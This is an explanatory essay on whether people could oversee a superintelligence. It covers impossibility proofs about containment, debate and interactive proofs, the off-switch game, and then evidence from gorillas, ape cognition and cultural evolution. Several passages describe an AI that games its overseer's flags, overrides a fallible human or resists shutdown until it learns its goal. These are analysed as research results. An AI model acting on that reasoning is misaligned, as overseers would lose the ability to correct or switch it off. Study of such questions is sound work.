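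### Right for the machine, wrong for people

Efficiency is defined by how well an agent's choices serve its own preferences, so a brilliant move by Deep Blue is bad for Kasparov. People who are confident in an agent's skill may therefore still have reason to object to what it does. The more skilful the agent is, the more a conflict between its goals and theirs matters.

Suppose a financial adviser gets only 1% of his sums wrong, but 30% of his recommendations are against his client's interest because he chooses them for the higher commission. She flags 80% of these and 10% of the rest, so her flags are right about 77% of the time, however good his arithmetic is. She would be seriously mistaken to dismiss her suspicions about his motives just because he is good at arithmetic. But a clever adviser may learn what makes her suspicious and save his worst advice for when she won't notice. She would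 then flag a smaller share of his bad recommendations, and her failure to object would be little evidence that the advice was good.

Vingean uncertainty is therefore reassuring only to someone who knows the agent's goal and shares it. Deep Blue's engineers knew the goal because they had written it into the program. In their essay on what they call the prediction problem, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we can't know the goals of the systems most likely to lead to AGI in this way. A common reply is that nobody needs to predict an AI's actions if its goals are good. They think this reply assumes what it needs to prove. If a system's goal is just a summary of what it tends to do, as when people say that rabbits want carrots, someone has to predict its behaviour to know the goal. If the system picked up its goal in training, good performance does not reveal the goal. They imagine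 a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. Outside the maze, with a supply of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red floors.

They grant that fixing a goal directly in the design would solve the problem, but they regard this as a technological fantasy for the kind of AI now under development. People therefore have to infer the goal from evidence, such as how the system behaves in a wide range of situations, and that evidence can be good without being conclusive.

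Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also offer a more ambitious argument that nobody can predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system is safe. They argue that no intelligent agent can be certain what it will decide before weighing the reasons. If a simple procedure could predict the decisions that bear on safety, the agent could run it on itself and know its decision without weighing anything, so no such procedure can exist. They present this argument as less rigorous than the existing proofs about checking programs, and they concede that it does not rule out probable forecasts. People often make such forecasts about themselves, as when someone predicts that he won't have ice cream for dinner.

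Their concession greatly weakens the argument, since nearly all practical safety judgements are probabilistic. Even the strict version seems too strong. A chess program may weigh millions of possibilities, but if the software that carries out its moves rejects illegal ones, anyone can be certain that it will not move a rook diagonally. That certainty comes from a limit on what the program can do and requires no shortcut through its reasoning. Such limits are much harder to guarantee outside chess.

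### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, considers an observer who, unlike those discussed so far, does not know what the possible moves are. An agent is cognitively uncontainable to people who cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. This depends on the domain. Within the game, a strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice, but the novice can be quite sure that it won't physically knock the board over.

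In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observers don't know, so they would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river. If someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would see no reason to think that it would cool anything, because they don't know that a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates at low pressure inside the house and releases the heat when it condenses at high pressure outside.

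The flagged-move calculation does not cover this situation. An eleventh-century observer can't flag bad air conditioner designs more often than good ones, because both look equally pointless to her. She could reject everything she doesn't understand, but then she would reject the good designs too. Otherwise, she must rely on something besides her own inspection of the design.

An agent that surprises people is not necessarily smarter than they are. Yudkowsky notes that an AI could be less competent than humans overall and still come up with strategies they can't predict, by searching a part of the possibilities that humans handle badly. A bug in Deep Blue also surprised the world chess champion.

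### Tic-tac-toe and pinball

Vinge's principle does not apply where humans can play perfectly. The players can fill tic-tac-toe's nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and most of these are mirror images or rotations of others. An adult who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly, so even a superintelligence could at best draw with her. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the superintelligence cannot act outside the game. He gives the example of a program that turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player.

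Other systems are so unstable that no amount of intelligence would make them predictable. AI Impacts demonstrates this with an idealised game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between them is 5 cm. Suppose there is a tiny uncertainty, d, about where the ball will strike a disc. Because the disc is curved, this makes the angle of the surface at that point uncertain by at least d/R. The bounce doubles the uncertainty in the ball's direction to 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, its position is uncertain by at least:

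2L/R × d = 5d

Each further bounce multiplies the uncertainty by five. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, after twelve bounces it is 5¹² times as large, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing that position much more finely than the width of an atom.

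Chaos limits the machine as much as the people watching it. Even people who can't follow a superintelligence's thoughts can be confident that it couldn't carry out a plan that depended on knowing where the ball would be after twenty bounces. But AI Impacts points out that some people are much better at pinball than others. Skilled players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they score most of their points while the ball's motion is predictable. A smarter agent could likewise avoid plans that depend on chaotic events, or keep correcting its course, as a thermostat does without forecasting the weather. So although chaos is good evidence that a machine couldn't foresee everything, it is much weaker evidence against a machine usually achieving its goals.

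### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People can sometimes judge a smarter agent's answer without being able to predict it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes most people a while. If someone proposes 83 and 97, anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the answer in a minute, regardless of how smart or honest the proposer is.

Many answers are not easier to check than to find. A novice who sees Deep Blue's move cannot tell whether it is good, because she would have to work through the replies, which is the same kind of work that finding the move required. She can wait for the result of the game, but by then she has lost. How useful checking is depends on whether people can test the result before it affects them.

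The people in the eleventh century could have tested the air conditioner, even though they would not have understood the sketch. If somebody had built and powered the machine, they would have felt the cold air within minutes. They would have learned that it cooled the room, which was the question they knew to ask, but not what else it did. In the twentieth century, engineers who understood air conditioners filled many of them with chlorofluorocarbons, and decades passed before chemists worked out that these gases were destroying the ozone layer.

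## What has been proved about containing, checking or switching off a stronger machine

Computer scientists have proved general theorems about which programs and claims a weaker party can check, and about when a machine would let people switch it off. Hardly anyone disputes the proofs, but people do argue about their assumptions and about paper titles that overstate what was proved.

### No checker works for every program

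Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues gave the best-known impossibility proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). In the 2021 journal version, they claim that "total containment" is impossible in principle.

The proof starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker answers "stops", and stops if it answers "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

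The containment proof relies on the fact that no checker can determine, for every program T, whether T stops. Suppose there were a harm checker that always finished and always reported correctly whether a program would harm people. It could be given a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the harm checker's verdict would show whether T stops. Since no checker can do this for every T, no such harm checker can exist.

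For instance, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. The harm checker would have to settle that question before it could clear the program.

This proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one whose program can simulate any other program and takes the state of the world as its input, and they assume that it has at least one harmful operation available. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop can also simulate any other program. The researchers acknowledge that people have so far safely run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, but they doubt that this would hold for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't support it, because the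 theorem applies equally to the programs that people already run safely.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can see what it will do. Engineers have also proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, do what their designers intended.

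Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They wrote that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine that could help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They may be right, but they don't prove this judgement about which machines would be useful.

The theorem also concerns only a perfect checker, which never clears a harmful program, never blocks a harmless one and always finishes. Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that people would not know whether the containment program was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI. But an overseer could set a one-hour deadline and block everything the checker had not proved safe by then. No harmful program would get through, although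 many harmless and useful ones would also be blocked. The theorem shows that some such loss is unavoidable, but not how large it has to be.

### What a restricted machine gives up

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no program can sort every possible AI into aligned and misaligned. They conclude that engineers should build safety in from the start. Engineers can do this by taking a few components proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. This method gives infinitely many systems with a guarantee of safety, though it leaves out many others.

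One of the designs by Melo and colleagues puts a judge between the AI and the world, a program that approves or rejects each output. The system replaces any rejected output with a harmless one. This works however clever the AI is, provided that the AI always finishes its computation. The guarantee can fail if engineers put the AI in a loop, so that it acts, looks at the result and acts again, because the judge has approved only single outputs and the loop may never end. They would therefore force every system to stop after a fixed number of steps.

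Nearly all the difficulty is then in writing the judge, as they acknowledge. A judge that blocks a chess program's illegal moves needs only the rules, but one for a system that designs refrigerants would need information on how each gas affects the ozone layer.

Real computers have finite memory, so in theory somebody could test such a system on every input. In practice, there are too many inputs to test. A 40-character message, at eight bits per character, has 2³²⁰ possible forms, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

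A safety guarantee may also stop holding when a system rewrites its own code. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next rewrite. He also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need a supervisor too. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that for any checker, human or machine, there are truths it cannot verify, so a superintelligence would face the same barrier.

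The regress of supervisors is less of a problem if the supervisor doesn't have to work out for itself whether a change is safe. The system proposing the change could supply a proof that it is safe, and a short, simple program could check the proof line by line. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this technique, called proof-carrying code, and counts it among the sacrifices needed for safety. The system would have to forgo every improvement it could not prove safe. People might gladly accept that, but a company would find it harder if its competitors had not accepted it.

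Companies often put separate filters around a language model to block dangerous requests and answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can do this reliably in every case without access to the model's internals. Similarly, a prison censor can't tell that a letter about the weather is a coded message if he doesn't know that the prisoner has the key. If he stopped every letter that might contain a code, he would stop nearly all of them.

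Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, surveys further results from 2025 and 2026, including a proof that a finite number of tests cannot in general certify a system over an unlimited range of inputs. But he points out that these are worst-case results and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. People often solve problems that are intractable in the worst case, such as school timetabling. However, nobody makes timetabling problems hard on purpose, whereas a hostile AI might look for the cases that its checker handles worst.

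### Requisite variety and Yampolskiy's wider claim

An older argument for pessimism comes from the study of control systems. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the *law of requisite variety*, under which a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in whatever it has to control. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives the example of a system with ten states, whose controller must be able to respond appropriately to each. Suppose the controller has only five responses, and no response gives the same result in two different states. Each result can then occur in at most five of the ten states, so the controller cannot hold the system to a single result. By this reasoning, people could not control a superintelligence, because it could do far more things than they could prepare separate responses to.

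The reasoning assumes that no response gives the same result in two states. An off switch breaks that assumption because it turns many kinds of misbehaviour into one result, a machine that is off. Likewise, a shepherd with a good fence doesn't need a separate response to every route a sheep might take. The switch has to work, and somebody has to press it in time. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do, and only what it will do counts towards Ashby's requirement.

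Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Ashby's law is one of his many arguments. In the published version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible". The word can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he aims for the mathematical kind. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe, and that safer AI is not good enough when human survival is at stake.

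Melo and colleagues' answer also applies to this claim, since the lack of a general method doesn't stop people from building particular systems with guarantees. A proof that the risk is above zero also doesn't establish that it is too high, since it could be one in ten or one in a billion. People fly in aircraft that nobody has proved perfectly safe. Yampolskiy's worry is more convincing when the risk repeats. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so even a small annual risk would have to keep shrinking for the total to stay low.

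### How a weak verifier can test an all-powerful prover

The theorems about checking are more encouraging. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power and may be lying.

Someone who can't taste the difference between two brands of cola can use the same idea to test a friend who says he can. She tosses a coin to choose a brand, pours it where he can't see, and asks him which it is. If he is right twenty times in a row, she can be almost certain that he can tell them apart, even though they still taste the same to her.

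Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson applied the idea to graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same network with the dots renamed. Nobody knows a method that can quickly settle whether two graphs are isomorphic for every large pair. Suppose a prover claims that graphs A and B are *not* isomorphic. The verifier tests the claim like this:

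1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. She renames the dots of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say whether it came from A or from B.

If A and B are not isomorphic, the scrambled graph matches only one of them, and an all-powerful prover can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A false claim therefore passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

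Greater intelligence doesn't help a lying prover, because the scrambled graph contains no information about the coin. The prover would have to cheat outside the protocol, for example by watching the coin toss. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the huge class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. For all these problems, a far more powerful party can convince a weak one of an answer it could never have worked out itself, with almost no chance of deceiving it.

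### What a second AI adds

Shamir's method needs the whole problem in exact mathematical form, and nobody can write human judgement down that way. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that can use a human judge without a mathematical description of how she decides. Two AIs argue for different answers, each trying only to win, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

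Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many are below 500,000, which fixes her figure for the upper half. At least one of the two figures must be wrong. Bob, the other AI, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has caught the error with some addition and one easy test, while the full count would have taken her years.

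Irving and colleagues prove that if both AIs in a debate play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs cover the same class, so debate doesn't widen the range of problems that can be solved, but it does let us treat the judge as a black box. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

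Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies. Their hopes for real debates depend on lying being harder than refuting a lie. They say only evidence can settle whether it is, so other researchers have since run experiments.

The assumption of perfect play hides a serious weakness. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that a dishonest AI can produce an argument so tangled that its opponent cannot find the mistake, even if the opponent is sure the conclusion is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offered a solution for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any single step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other side does.

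In one example, Alice has to show that most of 99 published papers support a certain claim, and she says that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a paper she wrongly counted, and ten independent picks will find at least one about 95% of the time. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, a single wrongly counted paper would be enough to remove her majority, and a random pick would find it only one time in 50. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too fragile, and if he shows this, Alice loses.

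Whether a paper supports the claim may itself need an argument, and so may each step of that argument. With five such levels, Bob's chance of ending on a false statement is about 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 debates would then expose the lie with 95% probability, whereas a full check would cover 99⁵ statements, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

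### Questions that never come down to one number

The judge can test the number at the end of an argument about primes, but an argument about whether a government should adopt an AI's plan for the electricity grid may end with a forecast of how voters will react in three years, which the judge has no way to test. Irving and colleagues give a simpler case, in which two AIs argue over whether a coin landed heads and nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate also could not have warned anyone about chlorofluorocarbons before chemists understood them, because neither side would have known what to say.

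Safety claims also fit the theory badly because a single error can make them false. "Most of these papers support the claim" can still be true despite a few errors, but "none of the 10,000 steps in this plan is dangerous" is false if even one step is dangerous. By Li and colleagues' measure, that is as fragile as a claim with 10,000 parts can be. Bob can point to the dangerous step if he can see which one it is, but otherwise a random pick has one chance in 10,000 of finding it. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of claim that the overseers of a superintelligence would most need to check. Engineers could reduce this problem by requiring plans in which no single step can do great harm.

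### The off-switch game

An overseer who finds a dangerous step still has to be able to stop the machine. Russell's answer to the gorilla problem is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists his three principles: a machine should have satisfying human preferences as its only objective, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

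Russell and three colleagues tested the idea in a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot aims to do whatever is best for a human but is uncertain whether she would like its plan. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch; propose the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 on average. If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, even though it thinks the plan is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human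 always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Now suppose that she errs with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This falls below 4 when e is greater than 1/3, and the robot then does better by ignoring her. Sometimes a robot should ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

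A more capable robot would usually be surer of its plans. With the same payoffs, this changes the human's position as follows:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

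When the robot is 99.9% confident, even a human who is wrong only once in 200 decisions is too unreliable for it to consult. This is the same problem as that of the observer who flags a strong player's moves, but from the player's side. The robot acts on its confidence even when that confidence is unjustified, so if it is 99.9% sure but mistaken, it will override a human who is right. Designers can't solve this just by making the robot more doubtful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more options to choose from.

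### When the machine knows more

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In its example, an AI helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth +5 on the new system but crashes the old one, which is worth −5. All four combinations are equally likely.

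If the AI always asks first, the user's best choice is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average result of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, so the user does better when the AI sometimes acts without her permission.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her, even if she reasons perfectly. A superintelligence might know nearly everything she knows. If the AI could tell her everything it had observed, she could safely make the decision herself. But its observations could be as hard to explain to her as an air conditioner would be to someone in the eleventh century.

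### When the machine has finished learning

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, as the last row of the table shows, and loses if the human ever errs. A robot that starts out uncertain may become certain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this objection, which comes from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its example, an AI wants to fill the universe with paper clips in people's favourite colour but doesn't yet know the colour. When people try to switch it off, its best course is to resist, find out that the colour is red, and make red paper clips.

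Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged the limitation that this objection rests on. In their game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Russell replied that getting a machine to learn what people want is still much easier than writing it all down. He compared this to writing a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress, but not towards a machine that people can switch off. He argued that if the rule for learning is slightly wrong, the machine will learn and pursue the wrong goal, and having learned from people won't make it any easier to stop.

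Their disagreement depends on whether the possibilities the machine considers include what people really want. If they do, and the machine learns well, it will know what people want by the time it stops deferring, so its refusal does little harm. If they don't, the machine can become certain of something false and stop deferring just when people most need it to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two related reasons why an AI might not defer: it might not value learning, and it might not be sure that it would learn people's actual preferences.

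Even where the theorem holds, the robot waits only when waiting serves its own goal, so the result is not strictly about control. It mainly describes how a well-meaning machine would treat people who might want to stop it, and it assumes that engineers know how to build such a machine. According to Astral Codex Ten, current training methods offer no obvious way to represent uncertainty about human wishes. Russell objected that this is true only of deep learning, which future systems might combine with methods that engineers can program more directly.

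*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two other proposals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, so that it could accept being switched off without being uncertain about its goal. Christiano suggests rewarding deference during training and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown, in the hope that deference becomes a stable habit. This would fail if the habit did not carry over to situations unlike those in training, and the first real chance to escape human control could be such a situation.

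## Why humans dominate other species

According to the second species argument, humans gained power over other animals because of their intelligence. This is an empirical claim that no theorem can settle, so it can only be tested against the record of nature and history.

### The state of the gorillas

More than eight billion people and a few hundred thousand gorillas are alive today, so people outnumber gorillas by over 20,000 to one. Nearly all gorillas belong to the western lowland subspecies. Newswise reported a decade-long study that put their number at more than 360,000, about a third above earlier figures, but falling by 2.7% a year. The IUCN Red List (2018), the standard register of threatened species, attributes the decline to poaching and disease. Its survey data end in 2013, and if the decline has continued at the same rate since then, about 250,000 are left.

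The other three subspecies are far rarer. Fewer than 7,000 Grauer's gorillas survive in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The latest completed counts, from 2015 and 2018, found 1,063 mountain gorillas. Only a few hundred Cross River gorillas remain, on the border between Nigeria and Cameroon. Mountain gorillas are Endangered, and all other gorilla subspecies are Critically Endangered, according to Discover Wildlife's *Mountain gorillas no longer Critically Endangered*.

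Grauer's and mountain gorillas are close relatives, but their numbers have moved in opposite directions. The Grauer's population has fallen by about 60% in twenty years. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre et al., 2016) describes how armed groups in mining camps lived on wild meat, including gorillas, during the civil war. Mountain gorillas have increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. Rangers guard them, vets treat them, and nearby villages get a share of what tourists pay to see them. *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that early results from a new census show further growth.

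The gap in intelligence between gorillas and people is the same in both places. It may explain why human decisions matter so much to gorillas, but it can't explain why some of those decisions helped them and others killed them. Many of the decisions weren't about gorillas. Berggorilla's *The APES Atlas* lists the threats at 70 gorilla sites, and the most widespread after hunting are logging, farming and mining.

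Human control over gorillas also has limits. Some scientists estimate that Ebola has killed about a third of all wild gorillas, according to WWF's *Western lowland gorilla*. Humans did not choose these deaths, and those who wanted to prevent them were unable to.

### Apes and toddlers on the same test

If humans dominate other species because of greater general intelligence, even children too young for school should do better than apes at every kind of thinking. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were about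 dealing with others, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an experimenter had just demonstrated.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that the other abilities of human adults largely develop from these. But the children also beat the apes at some physical tasks, such as locating a reward by the noise it made. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledged that humans might instead be special in their general understanding of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. This would give general intelligence a larger role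 in the explanation.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that the apes and the children differed in much more than species. The children had spent their lives among people who pointed and looked at things, while most of the apes had little such practice. The apes, aged 3 to 21, took the tests in cages. In an earlier experiment on pointing, Leavens had singled out the only two apes raised in human surroundings, and they did about as well as the children.

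Two apes are a small sample, and the evidence about cages is mixed. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* cites an experiment in which dogs were worse at following a pointing hand when a barrier was in the way, but the same article describes children who made almost no mistakes with or without a barrier. The children in the 2007 study also sat behind a plastic window, though each had a parent in the room.

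Results from other animals cast more doubt on the test. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons scored much like the apes. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a version of the test on which parrots often did no better than chance, yet matched the chimpanzees on the social tasks. The test is therefore probably a poor measure of how well chimpanzees understand each other. The gap in copying is so wide that upbringing and cages are unlikely to explain all of it, but its exact size means little.

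### What the lost explorers lacked

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people overrate their own intelligence. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) tells the story of Isaac Strain, an American naval officer who led 27 men into the rainforest of Panama in 1854 to look for a canal route. They ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. When their fishhook broke, they could not make another that worked, and they poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Six of them died before a British party with Cuna guides and canoes found the rest.

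Sir John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition had food for years and a well-stocked library, according to *The Secret of Our Success* (2018), a review of Henrich's book of that name. Ice trapped the expedition, and according to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Franklin died along with 128 officers and crew, though other people had lived in such conditions for thousands of years. The explorers Burke and Wills crossed Australia but died on the way back, unable to fish or hunt at the creek where they were stranded, according to slides for a 2016 lecture by Henrich, also called *The Secret of Our Success*. Their companion King made contact with Aboriginal people and survived.

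Henrich's explanation is *cumulative culture*. Each generation learns a stock of skills from the one before, adds a few improvements and lucky accidents, drops some of what works badly, and passes on the result. After enough generations, the stock contains skills that nobody could have worked out alone, and people can use them without understanding why they work. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a deadly deficiency disease. When researchers asked why they did this, the cooks said it was just their custom.

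On this account, a large and well-connected population makes faster progress than a small or scattered one, regardless of how intelligent its members are. Henrich calls such a population a collective brain. Suppose each person has a one in 1,000 chance per year of discovering a useful improvement, and everyone else copies it. A group of 100 people has about a 10% chance of finding it in a given year, while a connected group of 10,000 is almost certain to find it.

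The explorers' stories are good evidence that intelligence without the right culture can be nearly useless, but they can't show that intelligence is unimportant, because they only compare people with other people. Strain's men and the Cuna had the same kind of brain, so the difference between them had to come from something else. Howler monkeys had lived around the Cuna for centuries without learning to build canoes. Culture depends on minds that can copy an action accurately, remember it, judge whom to learn from and explain it to a child.

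Henrich accepts this and argues that culture and genes changed together, with human brains growing over the last two million years because there was more and more to learn. Other evolutionary theorists give more credit to individuals' ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Both sides agree that human dominance depends on unusual mental abilities but disagree about which ones. Chimpanzees match or beat people at a few things. In matching pennies, a simple two-player guessing game, they settle on the best strategy faster than people do, according to jasoncollins.blog.

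### Machines that share what they learn

The cultural explanation doesn't necessarily make the gorilla comparison less worrying. A very clever machine without a culture would be in Strain's position, but developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models begin with much of what people have accumulated. Developers can also copy a trained network exactly, so every new copy has the skills the original learned, while a Cuna canoe-builder might need years to pass on his skill to one apprentice.

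If Henrich is right, the capability gap that matters is between populations. A million AI systems that pooled their discoveries could overtake humanity even if none of them were much cleverer than a good engineer.

Some features of current systems work against this. A typical language model does not permanently learn from a conversation unless software saves notes or someone trains the model again. Copies of one model also tend to think alike. If 10,000 copies all reasoned identically, their chance of finding the improvement in the example above would be one in 1,000, the same as a single person's. Real copies differ somewhat, because they work on different tasks and their outputs are partly random, so their chance would be between that of one person and that of 10,000 people thinking independently. Much of what people know was also never written down, and Franklin's crew did not learn how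 to live in the Arctic from the books in his library.

Humanity is also a collective brain, with eight billion people and a long head start, and people can use AI to learn faster. Their advantage lasts only while discoveries depend mostly on people.

### Extinctions that nobody planned

Long before anyone farmed or worked metal, the arrival of humans seems to have been enough to wipe out other species. People reached Australia roughly 50,000 years ago or earlier, and most of its largest animals later died out, including a rhinoceros-sized relative of the wombat. Mammoths and giant ground sloths disappeared from the Americas towards the end of the last ice age, not long after people spread across the continents. The climate was changing quickly at the time, and researchers still disagree about how much of the loss hunters caused.

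Islands make it easier to separate the effects of humans from those of climate. Ground sloths survived on Caribbean islands for thousands of years after they disappeared from the mainland, and died out around the time people arrived. New Zealand's moas, flightless birds taller than a man, had lived through many ice ages, but they were gone within roughly two hundred years of Polynesian settlers landing in about the thirteenth century. Climate can hardly explain the timing of the extinctions on both the islands and the continents.

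Hunters could have done this without intending to, or even noticing. Suppose a slow-breeding species would grow by 2% a year if left alone, but hunters kill 3% of it a year. The population shrinks by about 1% a year. Over 25 years it falls by 22%, which hunters might easily blame on bad luck. After a thousand years, a population of a million is down to about 43 (1,000,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

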